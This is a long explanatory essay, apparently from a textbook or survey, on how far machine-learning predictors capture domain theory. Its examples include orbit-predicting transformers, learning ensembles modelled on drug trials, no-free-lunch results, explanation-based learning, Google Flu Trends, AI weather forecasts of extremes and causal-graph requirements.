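Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn that law. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its *R*² on held-out systems was above 0.9999.

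They then trained it further to predict forces. If the network already represented orbits in Newton's terms, this should have been easy, because his law gives the force directly from the masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and the distance *r*:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, the network predicted the rest poorly. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. For five samples of solar systems it returned five different laws, including

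$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

The same search recovered Newton's law when a comparison model had the true masses, positions and velocities.

That comparison makes the second model look somewhat better than it should. In the main simulation, planets did not affect each other and barely moved their sun, so a planet's path barely depended on its own mass. No network could have worked out that mass from the positions, and the force can't be calculated without it. But this explains at most part of the failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion. The search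 then returned *F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sup>*r*</sup>, which is also wrong.

According to *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), another difficulty is that adapting a model to a new task can corrupt the physics it has already learned. The adapted model might then produce nonsense even if the original network had represented the physics more accurately.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received positions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a starting code unrelated to the others, so the network learned only roughly which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added random noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

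They also varied how many past positions the network received. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough for a short time step Δ*t*:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with only two positions therefore has to calculate something like the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues tested how well simple linear formulas could recover each kind of quantity from the network's activity:

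| Past positions | Forces (*R*²) | Shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer history made more accurate predictions but had a less Newtonian representation. A developer who chose by held-out error would have picked it, which would have been the right choice for orbits like those in the training data. An ellipse correctly describes such orbits, but it would no longer fit if a second large planet came close. Someone using Newton's law could account for that planet by adding its force.

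The experiment used a simpler simulation. A linear formula that recovers the force does not prove that the network uses it. The researchers knew from Newton's mechanics that two positions would suffice, which raises the question of what theory should contribute to building a model.

Results for other scientific models are mixed. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found a feature inside GraphCast, a weather forecasting network, that corresponds to tropical cyclones. Strengthening this feature produced a stronger storm in the forecast, which remained physically consistent. But other features followed the model's grid and were often unrelated to the weather. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites a study of a gene model whose internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. It points out that such research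 interprets the model, not the world. Even with a complete account of a network, researchers would still have to check whether the domain works the same way.

### London's argument from medicine

Doctors prescribe drugs without this kind of knowledge. Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine is often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", in a passage that Ratti and Zuchowski quote. The evidence for a drug is usually an association between taking it and getting better. Theory plays a small part in justifying its use, and the mechanism may be unknown. Randomised trials nevertheless show that many drugs work. Machine learning has the same three properties, so on London's view, developers should test whether their systems work and worry less about explaining them.

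This is a serious challenge to anyone who demands a world model before relying on a predictor. On this view, training alone does not establish that a model corresponds to its problem domain, but users do not need that correspondence.

Ratti and Zuchowski treat the comparison as a *generative analogy*, one that suggests a method worth trying, but the three shared properties do not logically imply that trials will work for machine learning. In the 1950s, the physicist George Gamow similarly suggested treating the relation between DNA and amino acids as a code-breaking problem. Although a cell is not literally a cipher, his suggestion led to useful research.

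The method comes from an account of drug development by London and Jonathan Kimmelman. To turn a molecule into a treatment, researchers have to find out the dose, the timing, which patients it helps and which outcomes it improves. London and Kimmelman call this information an *intervention ensemble*. Doctors can also use it to tell when a new patient is too unlike the trial's patients for its results to apply.

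### Learning ensembles

Ratti and Zuchowski call the equivalent for machine learning a *learning ensemble*. It has three dimensions, shown here for the wholesaler's rule:

| Dimension | Contents | Wholesaler's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | Users, equipment, and the source and quality of the data | One variety of pear, summer deliveries, one type of thermometer |
| Performance | Error measures and the reasons for choosing them, uncertainty, results for subgroups | Separate results for supermarkets and corner shops; why delivering a spoiled crate counts as five times worse than holding back a sound one |
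| Function | What the system does, what people want to achieve with it, and evidence that the first serves the second | It predicts returns; the wholesaler wants to keep spoiled pears out of the shops |

The information can support reliability by giving positive evidence, such as good results with data from several hospitals. It can also help people avoid known failures. For example, if a record states that the training images came from one make of scanner, a hospital that uses another make has a reason to hesitate before using the model.

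*Ensemble-reliability* is a system's tendency to give adequate outputs consistently in its original context. *Use-reliability* is its tendency to do so in a new one. People judge use-reliability by comparing the new context with the recorded boundaries.

The function dimension adds the most to an ordinary test report. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish what a device does from the purpose it serves. A screwdriver, for example, turns screws so that someone can hang a painting. In the pneumonia project, the model estimated patients' risk of death under existing care, but triage requires the risk they would face without that care. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that a clear statement of the purpose and of what the data recorded would have revealed this mismatch, and they reject the conclusion that hospitals need a more readable model.

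This is right about the general problem, but it undervalues readable models. Doctors would have learned from such a statement that treatment affected the death rates, but not which patients the model ranked wrongly. The researchers noticed the asthma problem because another program had printed the rule. Ratti and Zuchowski allow explanation tools among their performance checks, and the pneumonia case is a good reason to use them there.

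The framework is also only a proposal. The paper illustrates it with past failures but does not test whether developers who write such records build more reliable systems. Its value, like that of an operational design domain, depends on whether someone records the factors that matter.

### What a trial can replace

A trial can show whether using a system helps under the trial's conditions, even if no one knows the mechanism. Suppose the invented hospital randomly assigns 10,000 pneumonia patients, half to its usual care and half to care based on the faulty predictor. Each half includes 500 patients with asthma. In the predictor group, the hospital sends the patients with asthma home and treats everyone else as usual. On average, 475 patients die in the usual-care group and 550 in the predictor group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 70 trials, so the hospital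 would probably detect the harm even if no one knew that the lack of intensive care caused it.

A held-out test could not do this, because it checks predictions against past records and does not change anyone's treatment. But the trial causes about 75 deaths that a doctor who knew how the hospital treats asthma could have prevented by asking one question. Trials are most useful for problems that nobody could foresee, and they are a poor substitute for existing knowledge.

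A trial's result is harder to apply after conditions change. A tablet made next year contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, and human bodies change slowly, but developers may retrain a predictor every month, and its domain may change just as fast. Grote and colleagues also cite work by Genin and Grote, which compares machine learning trials with drug trials and describes methodological problems that may make the machine learning results less valid.

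Comparing the new conditions with the old ones does not fully solve the problem, because any two situations differ in countless ways. Someone must decide which differences matter, and the trial's result does not show which ones do. In a trial on open streets, the shortest-route taxi model would have found valid routes 99% of the time, but with occasional detours the figure was 69%. Users reading a record of the trial would have learned of this risk only if its writer had thought to mention detours.

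Someone with an ordinary street map can delete a closed street and plan the route again. The taxi model has no labelled street to delete, so its developers would have to find the relevant part of the network or collect new routes and retrain it. The clearest advantage of models with meaningful parts is that when people know what has changed, they can change the corresponding part and work out the consequences before collecting new data. This advantage disappears if a model's equations are wrong, so these models need trials too.

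Medicine does not rely on trials alone either. Ratti and Zuchowski note a disagreement between supporters of evidence-based medicine, who give little weight to mechanisms, and philosophers who want evidence of mechanisms alongside trials. The second position is more convincing for learned systems used in changing conditions. The wholesaler could show by a trial that his rule reduces spoilage this summer. He can keep using the rule if he then repaints his lorries, but he should test it again if he buys a softer variety of pear. He knows this because he understands pears, and he could not have learned it from the trial or the number seven.

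## Domain theory and learning from examples

The wholesaler's understanding of pears is a small *domain theory*, a body of statements about the problem domain from which people can derive particular outcomes. He can use it to work out that a softer variety will spoil sooner, before he delivers a single crate. AI researchers have long disagreed about how much of this knowledge a learning system needs and whether enough examples can replace it.

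### What five crates leave open

Suppose the wholesaler records three yes-or-no facts about each crate, and has seen five of the eight possible combinations:

| Warm trip | Soft variety | Picked late | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | ? |
| yes | no | yes | ? |
| yes | yes | yes | ? |

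A rule assigns an answer to each of the eight rows, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. The five records fix five of the answers, which leaves 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 rules that fit all the records. For each of the last three rows, four of these rules predict spoilage and four do not. The records alone therefore give no reason to expect spoilage even in the last row.

The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises the example. *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, states it for any two predictors, A and B, and any training set. Of the functions that fit the training data, the number for which A does better than B on the unseen cases equals the number for which B does better, even if B guesses at random. If A does better for one function, reversing that function's answers on the unseen cases where A and B disagree gives another function that still fits the training data, and for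 which B does better by the same margin. Each function that favours A is therefore paired with one that favours B.

This is a statement about numbers of functions, and it becomes one about expected accuracy only if all the functions are equally likely to be the true one. The usual reply, which Domingos also gives, is that the functions people care about are far from arbitrary. The reply is sound, but a developer cannot work out from it, or from the examples, which functions are more likely in her domain.

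The wholesaler can use what he knows about pears to narrow down the rules. He is sure that none of the three conditions ever makes a pear last longer. Only 20 of the 256 rules are consistent with this, and only four of those fit his records. All four predict spoilage in the last row, but on each of the other two rows, two predict spoilage and two don't. If he also makes the much more doubtful assumption that the three conditions matter equally, only one rule remains, which predicts spoilage whenever at least two of them are present.

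Choosing the simplest rule that fits is a popular alternative, but which rule is simplest depends on how the data are recorded. *Limitations* gives the example of a rule that an odd number of the three inputs *x*, *y* and *z* are true, which is complicated to write using the separate inputs. If the data had a column recording whether an odd number were true, the rule would need only that column. Buntine (1990), in *Myths and Legends in Learning Classification Rules*, compares a badly chosen preference for simplicity to a drunk searching for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. The preference helps only if some simple rule is also a good approximation.

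### Guarantees relative to a chosen class

Learning theory offers guarantees despite the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain that the theorem is a problem only for methods that use nothing but data. Most standard methods also need a class of candidate functions, which a person chooses for each application, and the guarantees are relative to that choice.

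A basic result in Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, a review from around 1990, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a learner finds a function in the class 𝓕 that fits all *m* training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new cases from the same distribution is at most ε, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln|\mathcal{F}|\right),$$

where |𝓕| is the number of functions in the class. Take 100 yes-or-no inputs, an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence. If the class contains only rules that list required values, such as "warm and soft but not picked late", each input is required to be true, required to be false, or ignored. That makes 3<sup>100</sup> rules, and 1,129 examples are enough. If the class contains every possible function, the formula asks for about 9 × 10<sup>30</sup> examples, some seven times the number of different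 cases that exist.

The small class has a price, because it may contain no good rule. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses a version of the guarantee that allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the function *f̂* that training selects satisfies

$$R(\hat f) \le \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f) + \varepsilon.$$

If the best candidate is wrong 30% of the time, the guarantee is only for an error rate close to 30%. Sterkenburg concludes that learners have a reason to prefer simple classes, since these come with better guarantees, but that prior knowledge has to limit how simple a class they choose. A developer who knows that warmth harms only soft pears should not choose a class that cannot express this.

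Sterkenburg accepts the objection that this only moves the problem, since nothing in the theory justifies the choice of class. He follows philosophers who give up on absolute justification and ask how to proceed rationally from what people already believe. In the preliminary version of a sequel, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) adds that assuming independent draws from one distribution already works like assuming that nature is uniform. A change in the distribution once the system is in use undermines that assumption.

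### Learning from a single cup

If a learner has a full domain theory, it can manage with a single example. Researchers in the 1980s called this method *explanation-based learning*, and their standard illustration was a program that learns to recognise a cup. Mooney (1993), in *Induction Over the Unexplained*, uses the following theory:

- An object is a drinking vessel if it is stable, liftable and open.
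- It is stable if it has a flat bottom.
- It is liftable if it is light and graspable.
- It is graspable if it has a handle, or if it is narrow and insulating.
- It is open if it has a hollow that points upwards.

The program receives a description of one white, cylindrical cup with a handle. Dietterich describes the procedure for simple algebra problems, and for the cup it goes like this:

1. *Prove that the example is an instance.* The cup has a handle, so it is graspable. It is also light, so it is liftable. Its flat bottom makes it stable and its hollow makes it open. It is therefore a drinking vessel.
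2. *Generalise the proof.* The program keeps the rules it used and discards everything that belongs only to this cup. Colour and shape played no part in the proof, so they drop out, and "this cup" becomes "any object".
3. *Extract a usable rule.* The program collects the conditions at the ends of the proof. Any light object with a flat bottom, a handle and an upward-pointing hollow is a drinking vessel.

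The developer decides which level of the proof the rule's conditions should come from. "Has a handle" is easy to check and "is liftable" is not, so the program states the rule in terms of handles. A second cup that is narrow and insulating but has no handle would produce a different proof and a second rule.

A program that learned only from examples could not tell from one white cup whether cups have to be white. Here the program can tell from the theory. If the theory is true, it guarantees, as no held-out test can, that the new rule is true of every object, including kinds the program has never seen.

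The rules produced by explanation-based learning already follow from the theory, so Dietterich treats the method as a way to speed up a program that could, in principle, already derive the answer. The example shows which of the theory's many consequences are worth storing. One such program, LEAP, monitored an engineer as she designed circuits, proved that her clever solutions worked, and stored them as general design rules. Storing rules can also slow a program down. Dietterich describes one that saves a rule for each path it finds through a network, and checking the saved rules can take far longer than searching again.

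### Theories that are incomplete, intractable or inconsistent

An explanation is only as good as the theory behind it. Rajamoney and DeJong (1987), in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, start from three defects that Tom Mitchell and colleagues had identified a year earlier:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The proof needs a fact that the theory lacks | A program observes a heated mixture of alcohol and water, and a liquid collecting in a second container, but has no boiling points from which to work out what the liquid is |
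| Intractable | The proof would take too long | The rules of chess determine the best first move, but no computer can derive it from them |
| Inconsistent | The theory implies contradictory statements | "Cold pears keep" and "frozen pears spoil" contradict each other for a crate at −5 °C |

Rajamoney and DeJong point out that the defects overlap. Adding an exception for frost removes the contradiction about pears, so the underlying fault was a missing statement. In their distillation example, the program constructs three explanations, for alcohol, water and a mixture. They proposed that the program should then design an experiment to identify the liquid, though this was still work in progress.

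Mooney studied theories that are too general. His theory of drinking vessels covers every cup, but also mugs and shot glasses, because function does not explain why a cup is smaller than a mug. His method applies the theory first and learns the rest from examples. Given two cups, a shot glass, a mug and a can, the method first discards the can, which the theory already excludes because a can has no handle and does not insulate. It then deletes every feature the theory uses, leaving only colour, volume and shape. An ordinary learning program finds that both cups have a small volume and that the mug and the shot glass do not. The final definition is "a drinking vessel with a small volume".

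Without the theory, the same learning program concluded from the five objects that a cup is anything red, or anything white with a handle.

Mooney also calculated how much the theory reduces the number of examples needed. For rules that list required values, the minimum number is roughly proportional to the share of features that the theory leaves unexplained, which is three in eleven for the cup. The method assumes that the explained and unexplained features are separate, so it could not learn, for instance, that a cup's handle must have a particular shape if the theory already uses that feature.

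In tests on artificial cups, the theory gave a lead of 25 percentage points before training and 5 points after 30 examples. Mooney also used real records of soybean diseases and hearing disorders, but he had no suitable theories from experts, so he learned a complete set of rules from each dataset and then deleted a fifth of the features that the rules for each disease used. These damaged theories alone were right in 50% of soybean cases and 39% of hearing cases. With 100 soybean examples, the combined method did about as well as the learning program did with 200.

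That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the theories were built from data that included the test cases. Mooney repeated the experiment with theories built from 90% of the data and tested on the rest. The method still learned faster at first, but its lead was no longer statistically significant after 95 soybean examples or 110 hearing examples. These theories also wrongly excluded 5.7% of the soybean test cases and 16.0% of the hearing test cases. The method only adds conditions, so it cannot correct such exclusions, and a theory that is too narrow limits the system's accuracy however many examples it gets. A theory that is too general does not impose this limit and reduces the number of examples needed.

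### Where there is no theory

In many domains, people have no general theory that predicts well. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whose work in 1984 led to guarantees like the one above, calls these domains *theoryless* in his 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*. People judging whether a stranger is trustworthy, for example, have to rely on experience. Valiant calls domains that do have such a theory, such as the motion of planets, *theoryful*. A theoryless domain, as he uses the term, still has regularities, because otherwise nobody could learn from experience in it.

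A single problem can have some parts that a domain theory explains and others that are matters of custom. Gravity explains why a cup needs a flat bottom, but the cup's size depends on custom. Mooney cites an experiment by Ahn and Brewer in which people seem to have treated the two kinds of parts differently. From one description of a potlatch, a ceremony of Native American peoples of the Northwest, they learned the parts that served the host's wish for status, but they needed several descriptions to learn the ritual parts.

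In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, went much further in an article called *The End of Theory*. He claimed that with enough data, correlation is sufficient and scientists can stop looking for models of why things happen. His main example was Google, which matched advertisements to web pages without knowing anything about the products or the readers. He was largely right about advertising, because advertisers can measure sales directly, mistakes do little harm, and new data arrive every second. Success in advertising does not show that the claim extends to science, and Google soon provided a test of whether it does.

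### Google Flu Trends

In late 2008 Google began publishing estimates, based on people's searches, of how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to appear, whereas search data was available within a day. Google's researchers had compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 whose combined searches best matched those figures. For weeks not used in training, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

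In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 flu spread outside the usual season, and Google Flu Trends greatly underestimated it. Google revised the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits as the CDC reported. David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

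Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, Google selected search terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points from a few winters. Any term that Americans search for more often in winter will tend to match such data, and Google's researchers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. Second, Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which affected how often people entered the terms that the model counted.

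Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection of the CDC's figures from two weeks earlier, which used no theory of epidemics, did better than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two did better still, so the searches carried useful information. The project mostly lacked knowledge of how its data came about: why people search for flu, and what else makes them type those words. A doctor could have warned that people who are worried but not ill search too. The case is strong evidence against Anderson's claim that a large amount of data is enough, but weak evidence that every forecast needs a theory of its subject.

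### Whether machine learning can be free of theory

Philosophers of science call an activity *theory-laden* if it depends on theoretical assumptions. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) sets out the main positions on whether machine learning is theory-laden.

Wolfgang Pietsch holds that learning from examples depends on domain theory only for the choice of variables. Someone has to know enough about a phenomenon to choose relevant ones, but the method then assumes nothing about which variables cause which, or what form their relation takes. Domenico Napoletani and colleagues go further, claiming that no prior understanding of the phenomenon plays any part in building the model. The algorithm processes the numbers in the same way whatever they describe.

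Mel Andrews argues that freedom from theory is impossible. As Oh summarises the argument, theoretical assumptions shape data from the start, when researchers decide to investigate something and choose what to measure. Hansen and Quinon likewise claim that building a model requires expert knowledge at every stage. Termine and colleagues object that Hansen and Quinon do not separate domain knowledge from engineering skill.

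Termine, Ratti and Facchini think that both sides oversimplify, because building a model and using it are different activities. Building a model can be largely independent of domain theory, while applying it and interpreting its results depend on theory. The wholesaler's case supports their view. A training algorithm would treat his column of warm hours the same way if it held the brightness of stars. But someone used knowledge of fruit to choose 8 °C as the threshold for "warm", and the wholesaler needs similar knowledge to decide whether the rule applies to a new variety.

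A method that ignores domain theory still makes assumptions. If it treats pears and stars alike, it applies the same inductive bias to both, and that bias may suit one better than the other. So even if Napoletani and colleagues are right about how developers build many models, a developer still needs to know something about the domain to judge whether to trust the result.

### Weather forecasts and unseen storms

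Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because it has both a strong theory and decades of data. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change. Learned models such as GraphCast predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past weather. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), learned models are competitive with physics-based models and use a fraction of the computation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models now often have better average scores.

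This success still depended partly on physics, because many of the learned models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced ERA5 by using a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked the harder question of whether learned weather models can forecast storms stronger than any in their training data. They trained versions of one such model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015, some with all the data and others without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. Then they tested the versions on Category 5 storms, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

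According to the paper's 2024 preprint, all the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The average score did not reveal this because such storms are rare. Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin did less damage. Sun and colleagues found signs that the model could learn from strong storms in one region and forecast them in another, so it apparently needed examples of storms that strong, but not necessarily from the same region.

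Tests on real-world records gave a similar result at first. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, on record heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. HRES did better. The 2020 data included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that learned models tend to stay within the range of past extremes, whereas the laws of physics impose no such limit.

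Other studies from 2026 dispute the method of comparison. The learned models and HRES each produced a single forecast, but these forecasts answer different questions. Suppose that in a certain weather pattern a town reaches 42 °C, a record, three times out of ten, and 36 °C otherwise. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 37.8 °C. A physics-based model instead calculates one possible course of events, and so forecasts 42 °C about three times out of ten, though not always on the right days. A third kind of model gives the probabilities themselves. To compare all three, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

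$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *x*, *y* is the actual temperature, and the symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and for a single number the score is just the size of the error.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Records forecast | Average CRPS |
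|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8 °C every time | 7.56 | 0% | 2.52 |
| One possible outcome, drawn at random | 15.12 | 30% | 2.52 |
| "30% chance of 42 °C, 70% chance of 36 °C" | – | – | 1.26 |

Forecasting the average gives a lower squared error than forecasting a single outcome, but it never predicts a record. The single-outcome forecast correctly predicts some records, but seven in ten of its record forecasts are false alarms. Neither forecast shows whether the model behind it describes the weather more accurately, and the probabilities are more useful than either forecast.

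*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) deals with this by using past results to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. On that measure, two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings, including at record-level thresholds. Wessel and colleagues tested learned models that produce probabilities directly. For heat over land, these clearly did better than ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts in every region and at every lead time tested, and they missed fewer records.

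*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* describes results across the field as seemingly conflicting. Results depend on the type of event as well as the score. Zhang and colleagues note in a presentation that learned models predict cyclone tracks better than HRES but make larger errors in intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones improved on ECMWF's forecasts in several respects. However, the intensities they predicted stayed close to those in ERA5 even after further training on other data. ERA5 tends to make the strongest cyclones too weak because its grid boxes are too large to capture their cores, so the training labels may partly explain this limit.

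The newer results do not refute the experiment by Sun and colleagues. A record temperature for one town may be ordinary somewhere else, so the training data of a global learned model may include many examples of similar heat. Sun and colleagues removed every strong cyclone from the training data, so their model had no comparable examples from other regions. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still treats as open whether learned models can produce events more extreme than any in their training data. On present evidence, the claim that only physics-based models can forecast local heat records looks wrong, but learned models may still fail on events with no counterpart anywhere in the data.

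### Sutton's argument for computation

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their programs. This helped in the short run, but progress then slowed, and general methods that could use ever more computing power overtook these programs. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human strategy. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends that researchers build in only the methods that let a program discover things for itself, mainly search and learning.

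The argument is a strong reason not to write down how an expert performs a task if the goal is the best performance. Mooney's small-scale results fit this argument, since the advantage of using the domain theory shrank as examples accumulated. The learned weather models' average scores also fit it.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" does not refute the no-free-lunch theorem, because a general method is also biased toward some functions over others. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. This assumption reflects the visual world, where a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right.

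The rules of chess and Go are a complete and consistent domain theory, so success in these games is not success without one. The theory's only defect is that it is intractable, which more computation can remedy. The rules also determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and get a correct label for each one. A hospital has no such rules for pneumonia. If its records leave out intensive care, a larger computer will still find the same misleading link between asthma and survival.

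Computation cannot determine the goal either. Chess players agree on what winning is, but the developers of the health-care software had to decide whether to predict cost or illness. They chose the wrong one, and a more powerful method would have predicted it more accurately. Sutton's lesson is about finding a good solution once the task and the source of experience are settled, and he does not claim that computation settles those.

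## Building knowledge of the domain into a learning system

The wholesaler knows things about pears that are not in his table of crates. Before that knowledge can influence training, someone has to write it down as a *domain model*, an explicit representation of a problem domain's objects, variables and relations, made for building a system. *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling* (2026) describes the version software engineers know best, a diagram of the relevant kinds of things and the relationships between them.

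A domain model of the wholesaler's business would state that warmth softens pears, include ripeness even though no column records it, and treat "spoiled" and "returned" as different things. A data schema only lists the columns of a table and the type of value in each. The wholesaler's schema has a column of whole numbers for warm hours and a yes-or-no column for returns, and it would be the same if warmth did not harm pears. A domain model also differs from a trained model, such as the threshold of seven hours, which gives predictions without the reasons for them.

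Developers can use such knowledge in at least five ways:

| Form | Example | Gap it helps to close |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary for collecting data | A list of varieties, lorries and seasons | Inputs |
| Causal graph | Hot weather warms the lorry and ripens the pears | Hidden variables, inputs |
| Constraint on the predictor | More warm hours never lower the predicted risk | Choice among equal predictors |
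| Physical law in the loss | A pear warms towards the temperature of the air | Inputs without examples, choice among equal predictors |
| Probabilistic model | Each batch has an unrecorded ripeness | Hidden variables, outputs |

### A vocabulary for collecting data

WordNet, a dictionary made for computers, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, built a fuller description automatically. They searched Google's collection of digitised books for words that often occur near "pedestrian" and kept the 135 closest in meaning. They also ran five collections of photographs through a program that recognises objects and the relations between them. The result was a list of short statements, such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair".

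Barzamini and colleagues then looked for statements that CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, did not illustrate, and added 2,797 images from the other four collections to fill the gaps. One detector's score on test images, which measures how well it finds and locates people on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.38 to 0.60. When they instead added the same number of images at random, the score rose to 0.58, so about nine-tenths of the gain came from having more images from other collections, whatever the images showed. Nearly half of the test images also came from those collections. The researchers take the comparison as support for choosing images by meaning, but they report no repeated runs, and a different random seed might produce a gap of 0.02.

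A vocabulary is more useful when it identifies a specific gap. In an earlier study, *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) found that most of the image collections they examined contained no wheelchairs. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to a detector's training data. The detector's score on 106 new images of people in wheelchairs rose from 0.249 to 0.934, and its score on ordinary images stayed at 0.630. Part of the rise may come from the labels, because the test images were labelled with one box around the person and the chair together, and the original detector had learned to box people alone. Still, a random sample of street scenes would have contained few wheelchairs, so the vocabulary probably made a real difference.

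A wrong entry in a vocabulary usually does little damage. The automatic method also produced "pedestrian has-a motorist", which might lead someone to take useless photographs, but people would still label them correctly. A missing entry is worse, because developers may think their data are complete once they have covered the whole list.

A list also doesn't give proportions, so a collection with one wheelchair in a million images would satisfy it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes adding probabilities to the vocabulary. Engineers can then compare these probabilities with the frequencies in the training data, or use them to sample descriptions of new training cases.

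### Causal graphs as requirements

Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, propose that engineers draw a causal graph before they collect data. The researchers work at Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and Siemens. Their method relies on breaking a joint distribution into one factor per variable:

$$p(X_1,\ldots,X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i),$$

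where PA<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the direct causes of X<sub>*i*</sub>. For the wholesaler, the factors could be the weather, the warm hours given the weather, and the spoilage given both. If he buys refrigerated lorries, only the second factor changes.

The workflow has four steps, which the engineers repeat for each mechanism they know of:

1. *Identify a mechanism.* They pick one cause-and-effect pathway, using the requirements and what experts know.
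2. *Update the graph.* They add the variables and arrows, including variables that nobody can measure.
3. *Extract requirements.* They apply *d-separation*, a rule for reading from a graph which variables to hold fixed so that no misleading path connects the cause to the outcome. Those variables must then be in the training data. The same rule gives a list of variables that should be independent if the graph is right.
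4. *Check the graph.* No variable may cause itself through a loop, and the system must be able to observe the variables it needs. If it can't, the engineers may have to add a sensor.

In three workshops in 2022, two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers tried this on a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The first version of the device had relied on vibration. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade both shakes the motor and reduces its airflow, that a cooling fault changes the motor's temperature and magnetic field, and that a warm room also heats the motor's surface. The central part of their graph looks like this:

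- vibration ← broken fan → cooling fault
- cooling fault → surface temperature ← room temperature

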